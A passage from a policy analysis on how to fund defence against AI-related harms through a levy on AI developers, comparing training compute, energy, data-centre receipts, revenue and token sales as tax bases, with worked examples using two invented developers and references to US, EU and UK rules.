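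The second proxy was fuel economy, used to predict a car's lifetime carbon dioxide emissions. R² was only 0.29, and ranged from 0.17 to 0.34 in other samples and groupings of the data. Some models last much longer than others with the same rating, so they burn far more fuel before their owners scrap them. For cars of the 1990 model year, an ideal tax on each model would have gained about $3.5 billion over a flat tax, while one based on fuel economy would have gained about $0.8 billion. Under different assumptions about how buyers switch between cars, the gain from the fuel-economy tax stayed between 19% and 27% of the gain from the ideal tax.

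Adding a second proxy helped only if it explained variation that the first did not. Separate rules for cars and trucks raised R² by about 0.01 at most, while including each vehicle's width and the distance between its axles raised it by nearly 0.1. A levy that combined two bases would gain little if both mainly reflected the firm's size.

A regulator can't yet run this regression for AI developers, because it would need an estimate of the harm each one causes. Random errors in those estimates would also make the proxy look worse than it is. The number of developers is also small. With five, a proxy unrelated to harm would have an R² of 0.25 on average by chance, and with two the line would always fit perfectly. Comparing several dozen models or products would be more informative than comparing firms.

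### Lowering the proxy without lowering the harm

A regression uses data from before the levy, when firms had no reason to change their scores. Suppose the developer with a score of 4 finds a cheap way to get a score of 1 while running the same service for the same customers. Its rate falls from 8 cents to 2, but it still does 7 cents of harm per dollar. The sum of squared errors rises from 20 to 44, which is worse than the 40 under a flat rate. If the regulator fitted a new line to the new scores, R² would be about 0.15, so one firm's change would have removed most of the proxy's value.

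A fuel tax is harder to game than a tax on test results. Drivers who reduce their fuel tax by driving less also pollute less, whereas a firm may be able to change a test result without changing what the test is meant to measure. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues argue in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that taxing measured exhaust would encourage people to avoid or cheat the tests because the stakes would be high. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official test and pollute less only while it lasted.

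Proxies don't always fail in this way. When the US government introduced a new fuel-economy test, its rules had relied on the old one for three decades, and carmakers had a financial stake in the results throughout. The old ratings still matched the new ones closely. Both were laboratory tests, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with fuel use on the road, but it suggests that a well-specified physical measurement can remain a useful proxy for a long time.

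Small differences in a proxy can also change what firms do. Faivre and Cen consider tax credits for AI developers that pay the artists and writers whose work they train on. A credit based on the amount paid would encourage large licensing deals, while one based on the number of people paid would encourage many small payments. They also warn that a tax on calls to other firms' models could lead companies to build their own, which would reduce the tax they owe but not necessarily any harm.

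### Revenue against correction

A levy that changes behaviour reduces its own revenue. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, a US research group, Gordon and Patel make this point about current proposals to tax AI. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. They see the same conflict in taxes on the computing power used for training, whose base would shrink as training became more efficient. A tax on windfall profits would not affect use, but they expect such profits to be hard for governments to capture.

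Suppose developers have $10 billion of taxable sales and lose $1 billion of them for every cent of levy per dollar of sales. A levy of 1 cent raises $90 million, 5 cents raises the maximum of $250 million, and 9 cents raises only $90 million. No rate would give a state $300 million from this base. If sales fell by only $100 million for each cent, a levy of about 3.1 cents would be enough.

A cost-recovery levy exists to raise a fixed sum, so it needs a base that changes little when taxed. Such a base raises the money reliably at a low rate, with less disruption to useful activity. This low responsiveness, which Gordon and Patel present as a defect of AI taxes, is therefore an advantage, provided the legislature isn't also counting on the levy to make developers safer. Gordon and Patel also object that AI taxes would barely reduce a federal debt heading for 175% of GDP by 2056, but that matters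 little for a levy that has to cover a list of defence projects.

*Taxing Externalities* (Kotchen 2022) proposes that economists routinely report the benefit of a corrective tax per dollar of revenue. This ratio rises with the marginal harm and with how strongly people respond to the tax. Suppose each dollar of sales in the example does 3 cents of harm and the levy is 3 cents. With the responsive base, society gains $45 million and the state collects $210 million, or 21 cents of benefit per dollar of revenue. With the unresponsive base, the gain is $4.5 million on $291 million of revenue, or about 1.5 cents per dollar. A legislature could use the ratio to see whether a proposed levy would mostly reduce harm or mostly raise revenue.

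The conflict is milder when the state can tax the harm itself. After Alder prevented half of its misuse cases, the levy raised $10 million instead of $20 million, but the cost to victims also fell from $20 million to $10 million, so the state no longer needed the lost revenue. With a proxy, or with capability costs, revenue can fall while the costs it needs to cover stay the same.

### Matching the base to the purpose

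Faivre and Cen start from the purpose of a tax and derive the base and the rate from it. They distinguish three purposes:

| Purpose | Base | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct harmful activity | The activity or its closest measurable proxy, as long as the firm can still reduce it | Close to the marginal harm |
| Redistribute costs and gains | Profits, revenue, or returns above a threshold | High enough to capture part of the gains |
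| Fund regulators | The scale or type of activity that creates the need for oversight, such as large training runs or high-risk uses | Enough to pay for the work, with as little distortion as possible |

For corrective taxes, they add a rule about where to charge. If harm grows with use and customers have less harmful alternatives, a tax close to the customer works well. If the harm comes from producing or releasing a model and nobody can undo it, the tax should fall on the developer's decision to produce or release it. Their example is Birch's case, a frontier model that anyone can obtain without safeguards.

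A defence levy doesn't fit neatly into any row. It has to raise a definite sum, as a regulator's fee does, and the money goes to people who bear AI's costs, as in redistribution. But each developer's share should follow the harm it causes, as in a corrective tax. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on excess or windfall profits may suit the biological and other catastrophic risks of large models, though they concede that such taxes don't price particular harms. These taxes would reach the firms that gain most from developing large models. But they look like a weak way to divide the cost of defence, because they would undercharge Birch, as a revenue base would.

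## Training compute as the base

New York, California and the European Union all use training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a model, to decide which models to regulate most heavily. Large developers therefore already have to estimate it, so it would cost little to introduce as the base for a levy. But training compute has become a weaker sign of what a model can do, and it has never indicated whether a developer guards its weights or publishes them.

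### Two ways to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose how to estimate their compute, and describe two common methods. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (fragment of text), roughly two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model afterwards. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² operations. New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is more than 1,300 times higher.

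The approximation suits models that use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a developer has to count just the active ones. The approximation also fits badly when much of a model's training consists of generating practice answers.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the maximum number of operations each chip can do per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that maximum actually achieved. One of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which can each do 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% utilisation, that is about 6.6 × 10²³ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ at the same utilisation would require 56 million chip-hours, or 20,000 H100s running for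 nearly four months.

Utilisation is the easiest of these figures to shade. A developer that reported 35% instead of 50% would cut its count by 30%.

### What the count includes

New York's count of training compute keeps growing as a developer fine-tunes a model or applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to favor the behavior that scored well. A running total is enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a levy based on it could charge for the same training repeatedly.

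A levy on training compute should apply only to operations performed since the developer's last return. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and updates it four times in a year, adding 0.3 × 10²⁶ each time. It has performed 4.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total. If it owed a charge on the running total for each of the five versions, it would pay for 18 × 10²⁶.

A levy on training compute would raise nothing this year from Birch's open-weight model, because Birch performed no new operations on it. Hospitals are still paying to defend against the model, however. The legislature could spread the charge for each training run over several years, so that at least some money comes in while the costs last.

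New York's statute doesn't mention synthetic data, failed experiments or distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The European Commission addresses all three. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and, in distillation, the compute that went into the larger model.

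A levy should also exempt safety tests, since charging for them would discourage testing. The exemption for parent models is harder to defend. It does no harm if the same firm has already paid the levy on the parent, but it would let a firm that distils a rival's model pay almost nothing.

### Who could check a return

New York's office would have to use its rulemaking power to require annual compute figures, since developers normally renew their disclosure statements only every two years.

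It could then ask for both counts and check whether they agree. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss this check, along with whistleblower protection and monitoring of large chip clusters. They add that a company renting out chips could confirm how much computing a developer used without seeing its trade secrets. According to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, the largest cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it goes to training or to inference (running a finished model).

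A developer that owns its data centres keeps its own computing records, so no outside provider can confirm them. The regulator could compare the developer's levy return with its electricity bills and chip purchases, but these would show only roughly how much computing the developer did and little about what it was for.

Precision matters more for a levy than for a threshold. The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30%, partly because developers may have to make them before training ends. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, split a $100 million bill in proportion to their compute, and Alder used 3 × 10²⁶ operations while Birch used 1 × 10²⁶. Alder could report 2.3 × 10²⁶ and stay within the margin, which would raise Birch's bill from $25 million to about $30 million. A levy should therefore use logged chip-hours from finished runs.

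### How well compute tracks capability

Two 2024 papers set out the main positions. Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best initial filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what developers must do. Hooker was more pessimistic, arguing in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast.

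Heim later worked with Erben and colleagues on the 2025 study, which is somewhat closer to Hooker's position. They still call compute the best proxy available before deployment, but they say that the link between capability and pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, has weakened. They recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and advise against using it to track particular capability levels over time.

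Several published results show that a model's capabilities can improve far more than its training compute increases. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described in *Nature* in 2025 how it applied reinforcement learning to an existing model. The extra training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students from about 16% to over 70%. It took about 101,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for the original model, so a levy on compute would have risen by less than 4%. Developers have since put much more computing into this stage, so the gap between capability gains and added compute is probably smaller for current models.

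Improving a model through distillation and inference can use even less training compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 solutions written by a Google model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on the same competition from 27% to 50%. Making the model reason for longer before answering raised the score to 57% without further training.

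Training methods also improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that pace, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the compute. If all the models were equally old, this wouldn't affect anyone's share of a fixed bill. But if the levy spread its charges over several years, a two-year-old model would carry eight times the charge of a new one with the same ability.

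These results show that training compute can fail to reflect large differences between models. None of them measures dangerous abilities, though, and a model that is better at school mathematics may be no better at designing pathogens.

Thresholds also go out of date. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, a level that reflects the technology of 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it. A levy with a fixed threshold would gradually come to cover developers whose models were far behind the frontier.

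### Who pays too much and who pays too little

Even if compute measured capability perfectly, a levy based on it could assign costs to the wrong developer. In the case of Alder and Birch, dividing the $100 million bill in proportion to compute would charge Alder $75 million, although it accounts for only $20 million of the cost. That is closer to Alder's actual share than a revenue base would come, but Alder would still pay $55 million of Birch's costs because compute doesn't reflect Birch's decision to publish its weights.

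A levy based on training compute would be most likely to overcharge developers with large models and few ways to misuse them. New York's definition of a frontier model would exclude a weather model of any size because it covers only general models, but it would include a general model that its developer offers only for translation, behind strict filters. A developer with inefficient training methods would also pay more than a more efficient rival with an equally dangerous model.

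A levy based on training compute would undercharge developers of small distilled models and specialised ones. A model for designing proteins might take 10²⁴ operations to train and add a lot to the cost of screening DNA orders. Its developer would owe nothing for it under New York's definition, because the model is neither large enough nor general enough. Lowering the threshold to include it would also bring in many harmless models.

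Charging in proportion to compute also puts most of the levy on the largest training runs. If one model took 10²⁷ operations to train and another took 10²⁶, the first model's developer would pay 91% of the total. Capability usually rises much more slowly than compute, so a legislature might prefer to charge one unit for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁵ operations. The first developer would then owe two units and the second would owe one, or 67% and 33% of the total. This may track capability better, but it would give developers less reason to avoid extremely large runs.

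### Ways to lower the bill

A developer could reduce what it owes in at least four ways without making anyone safer.

| Move | Why the bill falls | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Split a run into parts | Each part stays below the threshold | Many returns just under 10²⁶, and models that start from each other's weights |
| Shift computing to inference | The levy counts only training | Fewer training hours, but more computing per answer |
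| Train abroad | The state has no record of the run | A model on sale in the state with no matching return |
| Buy or distil a trained model | Another firm performed most of the operations | A small return alongside high test scores or licence payments |

Splitting training across models is the easiest problem to deal with. A liable firm gains nothing by doing so if it pays the levy from the first operation, and the Commission already requires developers to add up the compute of models they merge or use as a starting point.

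Shifting compute from training to inference is much harder to police. Developers do this even without a levy, because letting a model reason for longer often gives better answers. A regulator could see the change in a cloud company's records but couldn't tell how much of it was due to the levy.

Developers would not necessarily avoid a well-drafted levy by training abroad. New York's Act already covers models that operate in the state, so a levy could charge for all of their training, wherever it took place. Checking a developer's levy return would be difficult, though, if the chips belonged to a foreign company that had no reason to cooperate.

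New York's definition of a frontier developer has a gap for firms that buy a model, because it covers only firms that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the buyer added 0.9 × 10²⁶, the buyer would probably fall outside the definition. The EU has a similar gap. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a firm that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

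A levy could charge the buyer for the operations used to train the original model, minus anything the first developer had already paid. This would raise some money from foreign open-weight models whose developers a state can't bill. But a small firm could also face an enormous charge for adapting one of these models to a harmless purpose, so the levy would need an exemption for low-risk uses.

Distillation could even add to the burden on defenders, because a smaller model runs on cheaper hardware and more people can use a copy once its weights are public. A levy that rewards developers for making capable models smaller might therefore leave defenders with more to do.

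### Taxing all AI compute

Levying inference compute as well as training compute would remove developers' incentive to shift compute from one to the other. Revenue would also grow with use, which suits funding costs that also rise with use, such as fraud checks.

Irwin and colleagues nevertheless prefer a tax on tokens. If a developer halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a compute tax on them falls by half, although the output is equally valuable. The same objection applies to a defence levy, since a fraudulent message does as much harm when it takes half as much compute to generate. Irwin and colleagues concede that compute may be easier to audit, and suggest that a government could combine the two taxes.

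Neither tax easily reaches a company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into registries of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. That seems like a lot of surveillance to set up for a modest levy.

The main case against a compute tax is *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US technology-policy think tank. Two of its four objections concern aims that a defence levy doesn't have. ITIF argues that a compute tax would do little to protect tax revenue, because labour's share of income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before receipts declined. It also considers mass unemployment from AI extremely unlikely. Even if ITIF is right on both points, hospitals would still have to patch their systems.

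Its other objections are more relevant. It warns that a tax would raise costs for users, particularly small firms, and slow the adoption of useful tools such as fraud detection. This is a good reason not to tax all inference, since banks would then pay more for fraud detection, but it is a weaker argument against a small levy on training. The earlier estimate put the extra cost of replacing federal cryptography sooner at about $1.6 billion. The largest cloud companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres this year, according to the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). A one-off levy to raise the whole $1.6 billion would equal about 0.2% of that spending.

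ITIF also expects a tax to drive investment abroad, and says that developers are already looking at Brazil and Mexico because of American opposition to data centres. Irwin and colleagues accept that high taxes influence where innovative firms settle, so they propose taxing AI where customers use it. Moving the computers then wouldn't change the tax owed. A levy on training could likewise apply to every model sold in the state, wherever it was trained. Developers might then withhold some models from a small state, but giving up the whole American market would be much harder.

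### Taxing data-centre energy

None of the options in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) is specifically a tax on training compute. Many apply to physical things that officials can easily find, such as data centres, chips and electricity.

In *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren calls for an excise tax (a tax on a particular product or activity) on the energy that data centres use, with larger centres paying more. The money would help pay for programmes such as health care, retraining and unemployment insurance. Virginia has already introduced a tax on data centres' electricity, the first in the country according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). The state kept its sales-tax exemption for data centre equipment, so it still subsidises building them.

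Utilities meter electricity, which makes the total hard to dispute. But Faivre and Cen point out that it is difficult to separate the part that goes to AI. A search engine's electricity might count, for example, if its results later become training data. They also warn that firms could move their computing to places with lower taxes.

For defence, energy is a proxy for compute, which is itself a proxy for capability. Two developers could train identical models and owe different amounts because one had newer chips. The charge on a single run would also be small. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts and the tax is 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a developer would owe about $800,000 for a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100 chips. An energy tax is much better suited to the costs that data centres impose on the electricity grid, which depend directly on the power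 they draw.

### Taxing data-centre receipts

In August 2026, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff proposed that data centre operators pay a tax on gross receipts (income before costs) at a "low single-digit rate". Senator Ron Wyden released draft legislation for the tax in October, as announced in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The revenue would go to workers and communities that AI affects.

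The August proposal exempts small company IT departments and most small local operators. All but the largest operators would also get relief for older equipment. If a fifth of a centre's assets, by original cost, were in service before 2024, its tax would fall by a fifth. The staff left open how to treat foreign data centres, but they would tax any data centre in space that serves American customers.

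The most useful part for a levy designer is the rule for companies that use their own data centres. Such a company doesn't pay itself a market price, so it may record few receipts or none. The proposal would tax either its actual receipts or a minimum estimated from the centre's costs plus a profit margin, whichever is higher. The suggested rule would apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to centres that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services.

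Suppose Alder's data centre costs $1 billion a year to run and the margin is 15%. If Alder records only $600 million of receipts, it still pays tax on $1.15 billion. At 3%, the tax is $34.5 million instead of $18 million. The rule would also apply to a large laboratory that trained a model and never sold it, which a tax on the laboratory's own sales would miss.

Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to any tax on receipts. *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* considers a hypothetical data centre with $220 million of revenue and a 15% profit margin, or $33 million of profit. A 3% tax on receipts would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. In Santa Clara County, California, other taxes already take 80% of the profit, so the receipts tax would take the rest. With a 10% margin, total taxes would exceed the centre's profit in four of the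 12 places Michel examined.

These figures hold only if the operator can't raise its prices. An increase of about 3.1% would cover the tax, and demand is strong enough that operators could probably pass on much of the cost. Santa Clara is also the extreme case; in Charlotte, North Carolina, the total would rise from 24% of profit to 44%. Michel is still right that the tax would hit low-margin operators hardest, and these may be small companies that rent out computers and have no say in how anyone trains a model.

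Michel would rather rely on existing taxes on profits and capital gains, which collect more if AI investments pay off. But Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A levy on profits would currently collect nothing from them, while hospitals and banks have to pay for their defences now. A levy on training compute could raise money before developers become profitable, but it would also charge them for models that may never earn anything.

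## Revenue and token sales as the base

Developers already measure their revenue for investors, auditors and tax authorities, so a levy on revenue needs less new record-keeping than one on training compute. It also takes the most from the firms with the highest revenue. But the law has to define which revenue counts, and that definition can change what a developer owes as much as the choice between revenue and compute does.

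### Four choices in defining revenue

The law could count the revenue of a whole corporate group or only that of its AI business. It could include or exclude the share of each sale kept by a partner, such as a cloud company that resells the model. It could count worldwide sales or only domestic ones. It could also let firms deduct their costs, which would change the base from revenue to profit.

Suppose Alder, the larger of the two invented developers, belongs to a group that also makes phones. The group's $45 billion of revenue includes $20 billion from AI, of which cloud companies keep $5 billion. Domestic customers account for $5 billion of the remaining $15 billion. Birch earns $5 billion, all from AI that it sells directly to domestic customers. The two firms have to share a $10 million bill.

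| Base | Alder's figure | Birch's figure | Birch pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group revenue | $45 billion | $5 billion | $1 million |
| AI revenue | $20 billion | $5 billion | $2 million |
| AI revenue after partners' shares | $15 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 million |
| Domestic AI revenue after partners' shares | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 million |
| Group profit | $9 billion | $1 billion | $1 million |

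Group revenue is the easiest of these to check, but a levy on it would charge Alder for selling phones. Senator Sanders's bill to take equity in AI companies counts only AI receipts, and would apply to firms with more than $200 million of them, according to Thomson Reuters. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* adds that mixed companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest. A levy wouldn't need such a drastic separation, but it would need a rule for bundled products. If Alder adds an AI assistant to a $30 office subscription and raises the price to $35, it will want to report $5 of AI revenue, even if half its subscribers would leave without the assistant.

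Worldwide revenue has two advantages over domestic sales as the base for a national levy. First, it includes sales to customers abroad, whose location is a poor guide to where the victims are. For example, a criminal abroad can buy access to a model there and use it to attack a domestic hospital. Second, developers would find it harder to hide worldwide revenue by booking sales through a foreign affiliate.

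### The correction to OpenAI's revenue

In September 2026 many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $70 billion. Under OpenAI's usual accounting, it was about $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher number came from an attempt to let investors compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners differently.

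If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. A developer records the full amount if it is the principal in the sale, meaning it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, and records only its share if it is an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which role they play.

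The difference would affect how the two firms split a $100 million levy. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in July, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Sales through cloud partners made up half of Anthropic's revenue last year, and it pays the partners about 16% of those sales. Counting only what Anthropic keeps would therefore lower its revenue figure by about 8%.

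| Accounting rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own method | $50 billion | $65 billion | $43 million |
| Partner sales in full for both | $70 billion | $65 billion | $52 million |
| Only what each firm keeps | $50 billion | $60 billion | $45 million |

These figures are for different months, so they only illustrate the size of the effect. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16% of their sales, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion of partner sales, more than OpenAI's whole gross total. So either its partners keep a much larger share, or the $70 billion includes sales that OpenAI normally leaves out. The Reuters report suggests the second explanation for at least some sales through Amazon and Google.

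A levy should probably start from the price the final customer pays, because a fraudulent message written by a model does the same damage whoever sold the tokens. But when a reseller sells access to OpenAI's models, charging OpenAI on the full price could make it pay a levy on revenue that mostly goes to the reseller. The law could avoid this by charging each company only on the share it keeps.

Annualised revenue is a bad base because it can multiply a firm's best month by twelve. OpenAI reported $6.7 billion for the second quarter, or about $27 billion a year, but its annualised figure for September was nearly twice that. Using actual revenue for a completed year would avoid this problem.

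### H.R. 10044 and the larger of two amounts

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, would tax AI sales to pay for a federal jobs programme. Representative Greg Casar introduced it with two colleagues on 6 August 2026, and U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) records its referral to the House committees on education and workforce and on taxation. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, describes how the tax would work:

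1. The tax would apply to firms that develop, modify or sell access to qualifying foundation models. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.
2. Each firm would take the fair market value of the tokens it processed during the year and multiply it by 2%.
3. It would then add up its revenue from AI services and certain transactions with related companies, and multiply the total by 3%.
4. It would pay whichever amount was larger.

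These are the lowest rates, which apply while U-4, an unemployment measure that includes people who have given up looking for work, is 5% or less. The rates increase if U-4 rises above 5%. The tax would apply to transactions starting a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency.

The token calculation matters only when the market value of the tokens is more than one and a half times the firm's revenue. Suppose a developer sells $6 billion of tokens. The token calculation gives $120 million and the revenue calculation gives $180 million, so it pays $180 million. If it also processes tokens worth $4 billion for its own staff, the token calculation rises to $200 million and sets the tax. A free chatbot could have the same effect, since it uses tokens and brings in no revenue.

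This depends on the tax covering all the tokens a firm processes, as PolicyRisk describes. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers instead to the tokens companies "sell", which would leave out internal use. A defence levy should use the broader wording. Tokens used internally would be hard to value if the model were unreleased, since they would have no market price.

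In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar says the bill taxes the larger amount because firms might otherwise redefine a token to lower their tax. Redefining tokens would reduce a flat charge per token, but not the tax under this bill. If a developer made each token twice as long and doubled its price, the market value would stay the same. The token calculation looks more useful against underpricing, such as when a developer supplies an affiliate at a tenth of the normal price.

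In the interview, Casar also responds to economists' objection that taxing something businesses use to produce other things is less efficient than taxing their profits. He says that profits may have little to do with AI, while a tax on AI would grow as AI displaced workers. In his May 2026 article, *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, he adds that such a tax would work even if employers fired workers before AI companies made any profit.

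A rate that rises with unemployment makes no sense for funding cyber defence, because cyberattacks don't become more expensive when people lose their jobs. Casar's May article gives a better model, the Universal Service Fund, which uses a fee on American telephone providers to subsidise phones for poorer households. Officials adjust the fee every quarter to raise the amount the programme needs.

### Charging by the dollar or by the token

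Several other proposals are called "token taxes", although most of them tax revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that 3% of the revenue should go to the government each time a model earns money. He said this was "not in my economic interest", according to The Decoder. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals are more conditional. According to Fortune (2026), they reserve permanent ways of sharing AI revenue, such as a basic income, for "unprecedented" unemployment.

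Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. The AI Daily Brief notes that this is roughly what employers pay in payroll taxes. The investor Mark Cuban would instead charge a fixed amount of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Digital Today reports that only commercial providers would pay, and that open-source models and models running on people's own devices would be exempt.

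Falling prices affect fixed and percentage charges very differently. Prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter in about a month in summer 2026, according to an index cited in Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI cut the price of one model, Terra, by 80%.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for 20 million tokens, and the developer then cuts its price by 80%, so the same tokens cost $20.

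| Proposal | Charge | Owed before the cut | Owed after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 | 3% of revenue, at the lowest rate | $3 | $0.60 |
| Amodei | 3% of revenue | $3 | $0.60 |
| Weinberg | 10% of token charges | $10 | $2 |
| Cuban | 50 cents per million tokens, the upper limit | $10 | $10 |

If prices fell by 80%, use would have to grow fivefold for the percentage charges to raise as much as before. If prices fell by a quarter, use would have to grow by a third. Cuban's charge would still raise the same amount from the same use, but an 80% price fall would increase it from 10% of the price to 50%.

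For costs that arise from use, such as bank fraud, a fixed charge per token is a better proxy than revenue. For example, two developers might sell equal numbers of tokens at equal prices and split a bill equally. If one cuts its price by 80% and its use triples, its revenue falls by 40%. Its share of the bill then drops from 50% to 37.5% under a revenue base, but rises to 75% under a token base. If misuse grows in line with use, that developer's share should rise, so the revenue base shifts it in the wrong direction.

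A fixed charge per token raises prices by a larger percentage for cheap models, which are often small and not very capable. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add 10% to the price of a model that sells for $5 per million tokens and 500% to the price of one that sells for 10 cents. That would be hard on a firm that uses a cheap model to run a simple translation service.

Cuban estimates that his tax would raise about $10 billion a year, according to TodayOnChain, which also reports the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's objection that it would put American firms at a disadvantage to foreign ones. Raising $10 billion at the full rate of 50 cents per million tokens would require 20 quadrillion taxable tokens a year. With the same number of tokens, a defence levy of 8 cents per million would raise the $1.6 billion estimated earlier for replacing federal cryptography sooner.

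Tokens also aren't a standard unit. Irwin and colleagues point out that two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and that the count depends on the language. They would therefore charge a percentage of the billed cost, with separate rates for different families of models. They would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. This avoids taxing the same product at several stages, but it suits a defence levy badly, because a developer that sold mostly to businesses would owe very little, whatever criminals did with its models.

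Only the developer sees exactly how many tokens a model generates, so Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of checks by the company that supplies the computing power:

- It first tries to verify the reported count from the outside, without access to the model's internal workings.
- If that fails, it applies a standard amount derived from average token use.
- If the standard amount doesn't work either, it inspects the model's internal workings.

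A company that owns both the model and the computers would have the same duties as other companies, which would leave it checking itself. Customers' bills might be a more useful check. A developer that charges by the token has a reason to overstate the count to customers and understate it to the tax authority, and a regulator could compare the two figures.

### How British regulators charge by revenue

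Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, recovers the cost of regulating online safety from the firms it oversees. It divides the total among liable firms by revenue (Ofcom, *Online safety fees*, 2025, updated October 2026), and nothing else about a firm affects its fee (CMS, *Online Safety Act*).

Ofcom charges its online safety fees on worldwide revenue from the regulated parts of a service, such as search results and users' posts. Firms must pay if this revenue is at least £250 million, unless their revenue from British users is below £10 million. Over 40 providers submitted notifications for 2026/27, and Ofcom sent the first invoices in October. Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window* gives Ofcom's planning estimate for the rate as 0.02% to 0.03%. At that rate, a firm with £1 billion of revenue would pay £200,000 to £300,000.

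In the first year, some firms failed to supply the evidence that Ofcom had recommended, and Ofcom had to send several of them formal demands for information. It now reminds firms to reconcile their figures with their financial statements and to explain how they split revenue between regulated and unregulated services. It also expects firms to count at least some of any revenue they would not have earned without the regulated service. This rule would work well for Alder's office subscription, because it is based on the revenue the AI assistant brings in and not on the price Alder assigns to it.

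Two of Ofcom's other rules would work badly for AI. Ofcom lets a firm count either the full value of sales through partners or only its own share, depending on how it normally reports them, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each keep their own method. Ofcom also based its 2026/27 fees on 2024 revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024, about an eighth of the September 2026 figure, so a levy with the same delay would shift much of OpenAI's share onto slower-growing firms.

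Britain's gambling levy is closer in purpose to a defence levy because the money goes towards dealing with harm. Half pays for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research. Operators pay a percentage of gross gambling yield, which Lewis Silkin's *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced* (2024) defines as what they keep after paying winnings but before operating costs. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists rates that differ by product:

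| Activity | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
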